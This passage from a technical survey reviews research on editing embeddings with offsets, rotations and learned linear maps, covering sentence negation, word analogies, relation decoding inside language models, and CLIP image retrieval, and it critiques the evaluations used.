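The cosine of 0.79 agrees with the reported validation loss of 0.000488. If that loss is an average over the 768 coordinates, the total squared error is 768 × 0.000488 = 0.375. When the true vector has length 1, a prediction with cosine c to it has a squared error of at least 1 − c², which is 0.376 for c = 0.79. The error reaches this minimum when the prediction's length is c, so the close match also means that the predictions were about 0.79 long. This shortening comes from least squares, not from "not bad" being weaker than "good". The training loss of 0.000411 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.83, so the map overfitted only a little.

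The sign-flip score of −0.12 is harder to accept, because it implies that the unedited vectors would score +0.12, a baseline Bayiz and colleagues do not report. If that baseline is right, the map raised the cosine by 0.67, which would be a large improvement. But it would also mean that the encoder produced nearly orthogonal vectors for these sentences and their negations.

Other evidence suggests a much higher baseline. Günther and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write contradicting sentences that were meant to be very similar in form to the originals. One pair, "A couple is walking together" and "A couple is not walking together", had a cosine of 0.86 with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. In about 71 percent of their test triplets, that encoder placed the sentence implied by the anchor at least as close to its own negation as to the anchor. A larger encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, did so in 32 percent.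 Bayiz and colleagues used a different encoder, all-distilroberta-v1, but all three come from the same software library. Cao also tested all-mpnet-base-v2 and another relative, all-roberta-large-v1, and found that they placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a good paraphrase in about 29 and 26 percent of cases, respectively.

The two descriptions of the dataset also differ. Bayiz and colleagues say that the contradicting sentences come from SNLI, where people wrote and labeled them. Such sentences can describe a completely different scene, so their cosines could be much lower. The sign-flip comparison may also contain a mistake, since elsewhere the paper gives the formula for cosine similarity as the one for cosine distance.

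The training loss does set an upper limit on the baseline. Multiplying every embedding by the same number is also an affine map. If sentences and their negations had an average cosine above about 0.83 in the training pairs, shrinking every embedding slightly would have given a lower training loss than the fitted map. The average was therefore no higher than about 0.83, unless the fitting stopped well short of the best map. Within that limit, the map may have improved the cosine by 0.67 or not at all. Anyone with the dataset could resolve the discrepancy by encoding the validation sentences and computing their cosines.

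Even a large gain would not show that the output is a negation, because a point halfway between a sentence and its negation can also have a high cosine with the negation. If the sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.12, the halfway point has a cosine of 0.75 with each. If they have a cosine of 0.6, it has a cosine of 0.89 with each, well above the map's score. Bayiz and colleagues report neither the output's cosine with the original sentence nor a search showing that the true negation is the output's nearest neighbor, one of which would be needed to rule this out.

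Plain cosine similarity detects negation poorly because topic dominates it. Cao changed this with little computation by giving each coordinate a weight. Using triplets of a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation, Cao took each coordinate's contribution to the cosine between the sentence and its paraphrase, then subtracted its contribution to the cosine between the sentence and its negation. Cao gave larger weights to coordinates with larger average differences. The result is a learned linear map with a diagonal matrix, used to compare sentences rather than negate them.

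Cao tested the weights on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark in which the encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three sentences that mix negation with antonyms. Weights learned from 200 of its examples raised the average accuracy of eight recent encoders from 59 to 74 percent. Without weights, two older encoders scored about 33 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Embeddings therefore contain more information about negation than their cosine similarities capture. But weights learned from simple insertions of "not" raised accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only about 2.4 points, so the useful coordinates depend on how a sentence expresses negation.

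### From negated posts to clusters of users

Bayiz and colleagues gave a neutral comment the average of the post's embedding and that of its predicted negation. They then averaged all of a user's comments into one vector. The choice of negation map therefore affects every user who ever disagreed or stayed neutral:

| Comment on post P | Learned affine map | Sign flip | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
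| Agrees | h(P) | h(P) | h(P) |
| Disagrees | A h(P) + b | −h(P) | h(P) |
| Neutral | Halfway between the two above | 0 | h(P) |

The sign flip turns every neutral comment into the zero vector, whatever the post's topic. These comments shorten a user's average without changing its direction, so they don't affect cosine comparisons between users. If a user wrote only neutral comments, their average would have no direction. Two users who argued opposite sides of the same posts would end up further apart than two users with unrelated interests. The learned map can avoid these problems if it keeps most of the topic.

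Without any edit, the clusters reflect only which posts users commented on, not their stance. Comparing them with the clusters from the learned map would show whether the predicted negations contributed anything.

Bayiz and colleagues did not report that comparison or one with the sign flip. Their closest remark, given without numbers, was that fitting the map by squared error gave better clusters than fitting it by cosine because it kept the predicted vectors short. Length affects how much a vector contributes to an average, so a disagreement with a vector of length 0.79 has less influence than an agreement with one of length 1.

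In their final clustering, Bayiz and colleagues divided 3,155 users into 13 groups and scored each user's credibility from ratings of the news sites that the posts linked to. In one cluster 34.7 percent of users scored below 0.5, while in another only 1.6 percent did. Bayiz and colleagues stress that the clustering did not use the scores, but they computed both from the same posts and stance labels. A user's score rises when the user agrees with a credible post and falls when the user disagrees with one. The cluster with few low scorers had only 61 users, who wrote 99.2 percent of their comments in r/democrats, while users in the other cluster commented most often in r/Conservative. Grouping users by the posts they discussed, with no negation map, might well have produced a similar gap.

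The stance classifier and the map's training data are two other sources of error. The classifier was right on 68 percent of its validation examples, so many comments probably received the wrong row of the table. The map was trained on short sentences like the one about the walking couple, but the posts were political headlines. The 0.79 was measured on the short sentences, so it isn't reliable evidence of how well the map works on headlines. Bayiz and colleagues acknowledge that a headline may not have a well-defined negation, and they define the map's output as the correct embedding.

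### One displacement for every sentence

If all the edits go from affirmative to negative, the average offset is no longer zero. Barančíková and Bojar found some support for using an offset. When they clustered the differences between edited sentences without labels for the edits, most changes from male to female words fell into one cluster and most changes from female to male words fell into another, as would be expected if each edit had its own offset and the reverse edit had the opposite one. Changes of word order and punctuation were among the least consistent.

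Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, tried a more elaborate version for encoders whose outputs all have the same length and so lie on a sphere. Their method, called RISE, has these steps:

1. For each training pair, find the displacement along the sphere from the original sentence to the transformed one.
2. Rotate the sphere so that the original sentence lands on a fixed reference direction, taking the displacement along.
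3. Average the rotated displacements from all pairs.
4. For a new sentence, rotate the average back to that sentence's position and move the embedding by it.

Freenor and Alvarez used GPT-4.5 to write 1,000 sentences in each of seven languages, along with a negated, a conditional and a more polite version of each. They then used RISE to learn displacements in one language and applied them in all seven. For negation, the average cosine between the predicted and true vectors was 0.788 across languages and three encoders. Bayiz and colleagues' result was almost the same, at 0.79, but the agreement means little because the data and encoders differ and neither group reports how similar the sentences were to begin with. Freenor and Alvarez also showed that RISE did much better than random displacements of the same length, but this is an easier test, because a random displacement usually moves an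 embedding away from its target.

The rotations seem to matter very little. Freenor and Alvarez also tested the mean displacement without the rotations, and a single rotation fitted to all the pairs, known as Procrustes alignment. They used two existing English datasets as well: BLiMP, whose sentence pairs differ in a point of grammar, and SICK, whose pairs are related in meaning. The average cosines with the true vectors were:

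| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Mean displacement | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Single fitted rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.62 |

(Elsewhere they give RISE between 0.62 and 0.74 on SICK, so these scores are best compared only with one another.)

The first two rows are nearly tied because the rotation has little effect on a typical displacement. The reference direction is the first coordinate axis, and rotating a sentence onto it changes only the part of a vector that lies in the plane containing both. A displacement spread evenly over several hundred coordinates has very little of its length in that plane, so for the encoders used, the rotation would typically change it by about 3 to 5 percent of its length. RISE is therefore close to an ordinary offset adapted to the sphere, and like an offset, it cannot undo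 a negation by applying negation a second time.

The single rotation is a learned map that did worse than an offset. It seems more likely that the rotation was too flexible for its training data than that it was too rigid, as Freenor and Alvarez say. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has over 500,000 adjustable numbers, and they had at most 1,000 pairs for each transformation in each language. The pairs can't determine what the rotation should do in directions they don't cover, and sentences in another language probably have larger components in those directions. This would also explain why the rotation did so well on BLiMP, where the training and test sentences were alike.

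Freenor and Alvarez also ran a test that did not depend on cosine. They trained classifiers to detect negation, using edited embeddings as examples, and tested them on 1,919 new English sentences generated in the same way as their other data. About half of the sentences were negated. The classifier trained on RISE's output was 93.0 percent accurate, and the one trained on the mean displacement's output was 87.2 percent accurate. Since the two methods had nearly equal cosines, this gap suggests that small differences in a vector can matter to a downstream model even when they barely change its cosine with the target.

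### Rebuilding the vector of an unseen word

The obvious way to make a vector for a word that was missing from the training text is to find sentences that contain it and average the vectors of the surrounding words. *A La Carte Embedding* (Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with averaging followed by a learned linear map.

Word vectors tend to share a few directions, and averaging strengthens the shared part while the more informative parts partly cancel out. One can remove the strongest shared directions, which amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix. Khodak and colleagues instead learned the matrix from words whose vectors they already had. For each common word w, they computed the average u of the vectors around it and fitted a matrix A so that

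v ≈ A u

where v is the word's real vector. They could then apply the same A to the average for any new word. There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work. In an idealized model of how text is produced, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had studied, some matrix gives exactly the right correction on average.

Two-word phrases show the effect clearly. For "Harry Potter", the words nearest to the averaged context were "which" and "but". After the learned map, they were "deathly" and "hallows", from the title of the last book. For "beef up", the nearest words changed from "but" and "however" to "need" and "improve". Adding the two words' vectors worked for "Harry Potter", giving "deathly" and "azkaban", but for "beef up" it gave "meat" and "out".

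Khodak and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer was known. Aurélie Herbelot and Marco Baroni had taken 300 words with known vectors and paired each with a definition. The task is to compute a vector from the definition and see how far down the list of its nearest neighbors the word's real vector appears, among about 259,000 candidates:

| Method | Median rank of the real vector |
|---|---|
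| Average of the definition's words | 3,381 |
| Average without very common words | 861 |
| nonce2vec, a modified training method | 623 |
| Learned linear map | 165.5 |

The learned map was clearly the best, but it seldom ranked the real vector first. Khodak and colleagues also report the average of 1/rank, which counts 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The learned map's average was 0.071, so the real vector came first for at most 7 percent of the words. Such a map can reach an average cosine of 0.9 or more with the real vectors of the common words used to fit it and still often fail to identify a new word from a single definition.

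Simple averaging was more competitive on a task that used human ratings. The task's designers invented concepts by blending two related words and provided two, four or six example sentences for each. People then rated how similar the concepts were to other words. With six sentences, an average that skipped very common words had a correlation of 0.408 with the ratings, compared with 0.394 for the learned map. The learned map did better than that average with two or four sentences, though with two it was practically tied with an average over all the words. Khodak and colleagues point out that they fitted the map to reproduce word vectors, not human ratings, so a smaller advantage here is unsurprising.

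In a further test on rare words, the learned map matched human similarity ratings better than every form of averaging tested. Retraining the word vectors from scratch with the new sentences included gave better results than the map.

### Changing the encoder as well as the edit

All these maps leave the encoder unchanged, whereas Günther and colleagues trained the encoder itself on triplets that included their negation data. Their largest model placed the middle sentence closer to its anchor than to its negation in 16.6 percent of test triplets before this training and 65.4 percent after it. The cosine between the sentences about the couple walking and not walking together was then 0.62, compared with 0.77 between the two sentences that agreed. Separating contradictory sentences is not always an improvement because, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge, someone searching for documents on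 a subject may want contradictory ones to stay close together. Anyone using a negation map with such an encoder would need to refit the map after the training, because the encoder would no longer put negations in the same places.

In *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder together with operations on its embeddings. Their system, InterSent, can fuse two sentences into one, subtract the content of one sentence from another and compress a long sentence. A small neural network performs each operation, and a decoder turns the result back into text. During training, the edited embedding had to be close to the correct sentence's embedding, and the decoder had to write that sentence from it.

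To test whether the learned networks were necessary, Huang and colleagues trained another version that used plain addition for fusion and subtraction for difference. They scored the decoded sentences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct sentence's wording appears in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. The learned networks scored 82.2 on fusion, against 59.0 for addition, and 64.3 on difference, against 62.3 for subtraction. Addition is at a disadvantage because it gives the same result whichever sentence comes first, while a fused sentence usually has to put the two parts in a sensible order.

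The encoder mattered at least as much as the operation. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kinds of networks and decoders on top of existing encoders, which they left unchanged. The best of these scored 47.3 on difference, well below plain subtraction with a jointly trained encoder. SimCSE, a popular encoder trained to judge similarity, scored 42.0 on fusion, also below plain addition with the jointly trained encoder. A learned operation cannot restore wording that the encoder has discarded, and training for similarity does little to make an encoder preserve it.

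Decoding also reveals errors that a single similarity score would hide. In one example, Huang and colleagues fused a sentence about wanting to do more than straight news with "They hired comedians who were talented vocalists", then subtracted the first sentence. The decoder should have returned the second sentence, but it produced "They wanted to hire talented comedians who were more vocal". This keeps most of the topic, but the comedians are now outspoken instead of good at singing, and hiring them is now something "they" wanted to do instead of something they did.

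## Finding the right word: analogies and lexical relations

Mikolov and colleagues judged "king" − "man" + "woman" by the word nearest to the result, so the result could be somewhat off and still count as correct. The analogy test that grew out of their work is still the best-known evidence for adding offsets, but one step of the test hides how far the arithmetic usually falls short.

### The analogy test

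Each question gives three words and asks for a fourth. For example, "debug" is to "debugging" as "scream" is to what? With a, b and c as the vectors of the three words, the test works as follows:

1. Compute x = b − a + c, which adds the offset from "debug" to "debugging" to the vector for "scream".
2. Remove the three input words from the list of candidates.
3. Find the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine with x. The answer counts as correct only if that word is "screaming".

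Removing the input words greatly raises the measured accuracy, even though nobody would give "scream" as the answer. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, left them in, the nearest word to x was c in 93 percent of cases and b in another 5 percent, so the correct answer can have come first in at most 2 percent. With the input words removed, the same word2vec vectors gave an accuracy of 60 percent.

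Some algebra shows why c wins so often. Let d be the vector of the correct answer, and let all word vectors have length 1. Then x is closer to d than to c only if

‖b − a‖ cos θ > ½ ‖d − c‖

where θ is the angle between the offsets b − a and d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine has to exceed 0.5, so they must point within 60 degrees of each other. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) found that real offsets are not similar enough to meet this kind of condition, and that their small size is not to blame.

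A search index that still contains the original item works like the test without step 2. Adding an offset to an item's embedding and searching such an index will often return the original item.

Even with the input words excluded, a correct answer may not depend on the offset. Linzen therefore also tried ignoring a and b and returning the nearest neighbor of c, which is the identity baseline with the input word excluded. This was right 24 percent of the time overall and 70 percent of the time for plurals, because the nearest neighbor of a noun is often its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still found 45 percent of the plurals. Adding the offset does help, but it accounts for only 36 of the 60 percentage points of overall accuracy.

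Reversing the questions also lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, although an offset that leads from "debug" to "debugging" should work equally well backwards. For US cities and their states, accuracy fell from 69 to 17 percent when the question gave the state and asked for the city, which is understandable because a state has many cities. But it also fell from 90 to 53 percent for well-known capitals, where each country has only one. Across categories, the changes had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the baseline that ignores the offset. The test therefore partly measures how many other words lie near the answer.

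Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, measured how much the arithmetic adds for different kinds of relation. They pooled 152,251 questions from four test sets and scored each by 1/rank, as in the definition test described earlier. They then subtracted the score for similarity to b alone or c alone, whichever was higher.

| Kind of relation | Average gain from the arithmetic |
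|---|---|
| Named entities, such as countries and their capitals | 0.420 |
| Inflection, such as "hot" and "hotter" | 0.345 |
| Derivation, such as "sad" and "sadly" | 0.106 |
| Other relations of meaning, such as antonyms | 0.000 |

In the last group, only the relation between male and female words showed a clear gain, so the most famous example of vector arithmetic, "king" and "queen", is an exception in its group. Country-capital questions, which suit the arithmetic best, make up over a quarter of the most widely used test set.

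Finley and colleagues suggest that an offset works when only a few words tend to occur near one member of a pair and not the other. "He" and "she" account for much of the difference between male and female words, while the words that distinguish "dog" from "animal" are far more varied. This is consistent with the theorem on co-occurrence ratios, which requires the same words to distinguish the members of every pair in the same way.

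### Maps for categories and facts

A hypernym is the name of a broader category, as "animal" is for "dog". Many words share each hypernym, and a single offset cannot lead from all of them exactly to the same vector, so in 2014 Ruiji Fu and colleagues used several fitted matrices instead. They grouped training pairs with similar offsets and fitted one matrix to each group by least squares, which made the mapping piecewise linear. To decide whether one word was a hypernym of another, they multiplied the narrower word's vector by the matrix for the pair's group and checked whether the result was close enough to the broader word's vector. On hand-labeled Chinese word pairs, this gave an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 74 percent, better than earlier methods.

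Fu and colleagues fitted their matrices only to correct pairs. A map's output can be close to the correct word but closer to a wrong one, and their squared error does not penalize that. *Negative Sampling Improves Hypernymy Extraction Based on Projection Learning* (Ustalov, Arefyev and colleagues, 2017) added wrong answers to the training as examples to avoid. This significantly outperformed the earlier method on three datasets in different languages.

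Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017), in *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, compared an average offset with a small neural network on facts from Freebase, a large public database. Given an entity and a relation, such as Nepal and "capital", each method had to predict the vector of the answer. The offset's average score by 1/rank was 0.14, and the network's was 0.22. A baseline that ignored the entity and listed the relation's most frequent answers scored 0.06. The network did better in all seven subject areas, but the two methods made different kinds of mistakes:

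| Question | Correct answer | Average offset | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of Japan | Asia | Japan | Asia |
| Continent of Kazakhstan | Asia | Central Asia | Asia |
| Capital of Nepal | Kathmandu | Nepal | Dhaka |
| Capital of Venezuela | Caracas | Caracas | Quito |

The offset method sometimes returned the starting word, as in Linzen's test. The network almost always gave an answer of the right type, though often one belonging to a nearby country.

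Besides being fitted, the network was nonlinear, learned all the relations in a subject area together, and was trained with a penalty for predictions that came close to a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues did not test a fitted linear map, so their comparison doesn't show which of these advantages mattered.

Both methods failed on relations with many correct answers, probably because their predictions tended toward an average of the answers. For a country's disputed territories, for example, each scored 0.01. Some relations with only one answer were also hard, such as a country's former currency. Gupta and colleagues think this is because such facts appear in specific constructions, like "X used to pay with Y", which word vectors trained on unordered neighboring words can't capture.

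### Memorizing typical answers

The network's wrong capitals raise the main objection to learned maps, which Omer Levy and colleagues set out in 2015. They studied classifiers that receive two words and decide whether the second is a hypernym of the first. If the training data includes "dog, animal", "cat, animal" and "horse, animal", a classifier can learn that "animal" is usually a correct second word and ignore the first word. It will then do well on new pairs that end in "animal", but it may accept "banana, animal" too. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorization and concluded that the methods they tested had learned only whether one of the words was a typical hypernym, not a relation between the two.

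A map that predicts vectors can also give correct answers that don't depend on its input. For example, an affine map with a matrix of zeros returns its constant vector for every input. If that constant is near the vector for "animal", the map will be right whenever the answer is "animal".

Splitting the pairs at random into training and test sets does not reveal the problem, because "animal" will appear in both. A lexical split separates the words first:

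1. Divide the vocabulary into training words and test words.
2. Train only on pairs in which both words are training words.
3. Test only on pairs in which both are test words.
4. Discard every pair that mixes the two.

Dividing the vocabulary into random halves discards about half of the pairs, and a classifier could still learn what the vectors of broad category words have in common and recognize new ones. A useful additional check is to mismatch the test pairs, for instance by pairing "banana" with "animal", and see how many the classifier accepts.

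A lexical split is too strict for relations with only a few possible answers, because a map doesn't need to predict continents that were absent from its training data. Comparing the map with a list of the most frequent answers is more informative for these relations, and Gupta and colleagues report such a comparison. For the tournaments a country takes part in, their network and the frequency list both scored 0.88, so the network may have learned nothing about individual countries. For continents, the network scored 0.77 and the list only 0.29, so the network must have used the country's vector to choose among the continents, even though all of them appeared in training.

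### Rotations and matrices in place of an offset

Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, asked whether a rotation or a general linear map could represent word relations as well as an offset does. (The rotations could include a reflection.) The evaluation used the same 14 categories as Linzen's but averaged the offset over all the pairs in a category:

| Edit | Accuracy | Average cosine with the correct vector |
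|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | 78.2% | 0.768 |
| Rotation | 76.1% | 0.743 |
| Linear map | 79.8% | 0.749 |

Ethayarajh took 2,000 random words, added the mean offset r to each of their vectors, and found the rotation and the matrix that best reproduced the shifted vectors. Both therefore approximate the offset, so the last row doesn't show that learning works better. Fitting them directly to word pairs would have led to overfitting, because most categories have fewer pairs than the vectors have dimensions.

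For the linear map, the least-squares formula shows what such an imitation looks like. It simplifies to

A = I + r uᵀ

where u is the vector whose dot product with the sampled words comes as close as possible to 1. Applying A to a word vector v gives v + (u · v) r. The map moves every word in the same direction as the offset does, and only the distance varies from word to word.

Most of the map's lead in accuracy comes from the currency category, where it found 47 percent of the currencies and the offset found 27 percent, a difference of about six words. In the other 13 categories the two were practically tied. Ethayarajh evaluated all three edits on the same pairs that had supplied the mean offset, so none of the scores measures how well an edit works on new pairs. The results do show that at least one simple operation besides an offset is compatible with success on analogies.

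Fitting a matrix directly is more practical for translation between languages, where dictionaries supply many word pairs. In *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020) proved that the correct map between two languages' word vectors is affine exactly when it preserves the parallelograms that analogies form.

### Analogies inside a language model

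A language model's activation for a word encodes much more than the word's meaning, including its spelling and grammatical form. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that this extra information interferes with analogies in Meta's Llama-2-7b. They put a phrase such as "She travelled to" before each word, took the activation at the word's last token, and tested analogies such as whether Athens − Greece + China came closest to Beijing. With the raw activations, the nearest word was correct 47 percent of the time.

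To isolate the meaning, Feucht and colleagues used the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Each head has a fixed matrix that determines what it adds to the model's activations from the positions it attends to. Earlier work had identified heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. They summed the matrices of the top 80 meaning-copying heads and multiplied every activation by the result, L. Accuracy rose to 80 percent. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when it was given five worked examples and asked to complete the next.

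The entries of L come from the model's own weights, which were trained to predict text. Nobody fitted L to analogy pairs, so the improvement cannot come from memorizing the answers. Because L is a matrix, L(a) − L(b) + L(c) equals L(a − b + c), so the edited activation is still a − b + c before L is applied. L changes how much each difference between activations counts in the nearest-neighbor search, much as Cao's coordinate weights did for sentences and their negations.

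Adding up the matrices of all the heads, instead of only selected ones, worked less well on most tasks. Tasks that change a word's spelling, such as "code" to "coding", worked better with the token-copying heads. Only a small part of L seems necessary, since keeping only 256 of its 4,096 independent directions did not reduce accuracy.

These scores are not directly comparable with Linzen's. Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in the same task, which is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary. However, they seem to have left the input words among the candidates, because they report that wrong answers were often input words. The transformation therefore reduced Linzen's problem but did not eliminate it.

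It also didn't help with opposites. Feucht and colleagues had expected this, because taking the opposite twice should return the original word, and adding the same offset twice doesn't. But the pairs in that task, such as "likely" and "unlikely", all go from the plain word to the negated one, so this may not be the whole explanation. In Ethayarajh's evaluation, the mean offset found 52 percent of the answers in the same category, although it had the advantage of being computed from the same pairs it was tested on. Tasks in which many words share an answer, such as giving a word's first letter, often failed as well.

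### From a subject to a fact about it

Language models can also supply the map themselves. In 2001, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing concepts as vectors and relations as matrices, and called the method linear relational embedding. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside existing models. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it somehow gets from its activation for "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The model's computation has many nonlinear steps, but Hernandez and colleagues tested whether one affine map per relation could stand in for it:

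o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's activation at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the next token. They computed W by averaging the Jacobians from eight example subjects, and they computed the constant vector b from the same examples. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that shows how a small change in each coordinate of s changes each coordinate of o. The factor β, which is greater than 1, corrects for W underestimating how much o changes.

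Eight examples supply only eight pairs of vectors, which is far too few for an ordinary fit. But each Jacobian is a full matrix, with over 16 million entries for GPT-J, the main model in the study. The maps from the Jacobians agreed with the model's own answers more often than a linear regression fitted to eight examples, an offset averaged over eight examples, or s left unchanged.

The team collected 47 relations and tested the maps only on facts that the model got right. For 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For companies and their CEOs, no method exceeded 6 percent agreement. GPT-J named 69 of the CEOs correctly, so it had this information, but no single affine map from one layer could extract it.

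Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps in reverse to edit the subject's activation. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument to "guitar", they took the output activation for a guitarist, subtracted the one for Miles Davis, multiplied the difference by an approximate inverse of W, and added the result to the activation for "Miles Davis". For almost all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the forward map's prediction matched the model's. An affine map can thus be accurate enough to change the model's answer even when it approximates the model's computation poorly.

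### What later work found in these maps

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between word forms, a matrix works well with or without the constant vector.

Some of the failures that Hernandez and colleagues reported may come from the way they estimated the maps. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the probabilities that a model assigns to a few possible answers. For example, the probe predicted from a sentence's activation alone whether the model would label it past, present or future. They found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed, but the fit depended on the model, the layer and the wording of the question. For tense, the fit was much closer in Llama-3.1 than in the smaller Gemma-2. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*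 (2026) also used more examples per relation and found linear encoding where Hernandez and colleagues had reported none. This encoding was strongest roughly 50 to 80 percent of the way through the network.

A close linear fit means little if the model gives nearly the same answer to everything, because the constant term alone can then reproduce that answer. Valer and colleagues therefore measured how much the model's answers varied. The Jacobian maps can have a similar problem. Their output is the average output for the example subjects plus a correction for how the new subject differs from them. If β is too small, the average dominates and the map returns much the same answer for every subject.

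In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) revived Levy's objection in a different form. They applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Three of the maps were for the gender that people associate with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics. These maps were interchangeable, and each was correct on about 65 percent of the others' subjects. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. Christ and colleagues concluded that these maps mostly extract broad properties. For example, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish belong together because both find the country associated with the subject.

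The map still has to produce the right country for each subject, so this is more than memorizing one typical answer. But a "capital of" map might also return France for a French cheese, so someone who relies on it to check that a city is a capital could be badly misled.

Christ and colleagues also trained a compact system that produces the maps for many relations at once. On new subjects from 79 relations, its maps were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for always giving the relation's most common answer. The maps beat this baseline for 49 relations, tied with it for 8 and did worse for 22. The system could produce a map for an unseen relation only if its training data included a very similar one. Arithmetic was an exception, since after training on operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", the system produced maps for new operations that were right 96 percent of the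 time, probably because the training operations covered that narrow domain so densely.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why learned maps work much better for some relations than for others. In OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, the map for capital cities matched the model's answer for 87.5 percent of countries, but the map for people's fathers matched it for only 7.5 percent of people. They suspected that the difference depended more on what the subject's activation already contained than on the relation. To test this, they used the neutral prompt "X is known for" to estimate which words the model was likely to produce about each subject, then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the actual question.

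The ranking used no information about the relation, yet it had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of the affine maps across 28 relations. Paris is among the first things a model associates with France, but a person's father is seldom among the first things it associates with that person. An affine map may therefore work mainly by extracting information that is already prominent in the activation.

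The exceptions to this pattern raise the problem of typical answers again. Maps for the gender of a first name did better than the ranking predicted, which is easy when there are only two likely answers. Maps for a person's university also did better than predicted, but the scoring counts only the first token of the answer. That token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match the model on most of them without distinguishing one university from another. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each map's layer and scaling factor using the same subjects they scored it on, so even the 87.5 percent for capitals may be somewhat too high for new countries.

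## Editing images and image searches through embeddings

Some models embed images and captions in the same space, so a change described in words can be applied to a picture. Subtracting the embedding of "cat" from that of a cat photograph and adding the embedding of "dog" should turn the cat into a dog. How well this works depends largely on the system that uses the resulting embedding, which may search existing images or generate a new one.

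### Two encoders and the gap between them

OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of length 1. During training, the model receives a batch of images with their captions and has to match them up. For image x_i with caption y_i, the loss is

−log [ exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / τ) ]

and a second term does the same for each caption. The temperature τ, which ended up at 0.01 in CLIP, controls how much small differences in cosine count.

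Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image and caption embeddings occupy completely separate regions, with centers 0.82 apart. This gap can persist in training because adding the same number to every cosine doesn't change the loss. An image only needs to be closer to its own caption than to other captions. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, the median cosine between an image and the name of something it shows was only about 0.22.

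Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the encoders' random starting weights, which confine each encoder's outputs to its own narrow cone, and partly to the loss. When they aligned the two groups before training, the distance between the centers grew from 0.04 to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap appears even in an idealized setting without the causes proposed earlier, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. The gap is still common in models of this kind, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

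Shifting each group by a constant vector can narrow the gap, but this doesn't reliably improve performance. Liang and colleagues got their best accuracy on one set of everyday photographs by widening the gap, and on satellite images by narrowing it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that narrowing the gap after training can make a model perform worse.

A constant gap between text and image embeddings should do little harm when someone subtracts one text embedding from another, because the gap cancels. It matters much more when someone uses a text embedding in place of an image embedding.

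### Turning a cat into a dog by searching

Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, built a benchmark called SIMAT to test the subtraction. It has 5,989 images and 17,996 requests to change the subject, the object or the relation between them. The edited vector is

x = E(image) + λ [E(new word) − E(old word)]

where E is the encoder for the image or word and λ sets the strength of the edit. The search returns the image closest to x, excluding the original. A separate model, OSCAR, then judges whether a caption describing the intended result fits the retrieved image. Couairon and colleagues kept only requests for which OSCAR rejected the original image, so leaving the picture unchanged would fail.

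The unmodified CLIP did poorly:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Add the text difference (λ = 1) | 15.9% |
| Add three times the text difference (λ = 3) | 35.4% |
| Replace the image with its closest caption, then add the difference | 39.7% |
| Search with the target caption itself | 65.9% |

As in the analogy test, an edit has to move the vector far enough in the right direction that it ends up closer to the target than to the original. The search excludes the original, but other pictures of cats on grass can still be closer to the edited vector than the target is. Tripling λ moves the vector three times as far, but a very large λ would make the edit outweigh the original image.

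Couairon and colleagues then trained a linear layer on top of each encoder, using ordinary captioned photographs. This raised the success rate to 48.2 percent with λ = 1. They describe the gain as 33 points, but it is only about 13 points over the unmodified model with λ = 3. The training used no before-and-after pairs, and the edit was still an addition, so they fitted the space in which the addition took place.

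The best temperature for this training was 0.1, ten times CLIP's. Liang and colleagues found that fine-tuning at this temperature or higher greatly reduces the gap or closes it. Since a constant gap cancels in the subtraction, closing it alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

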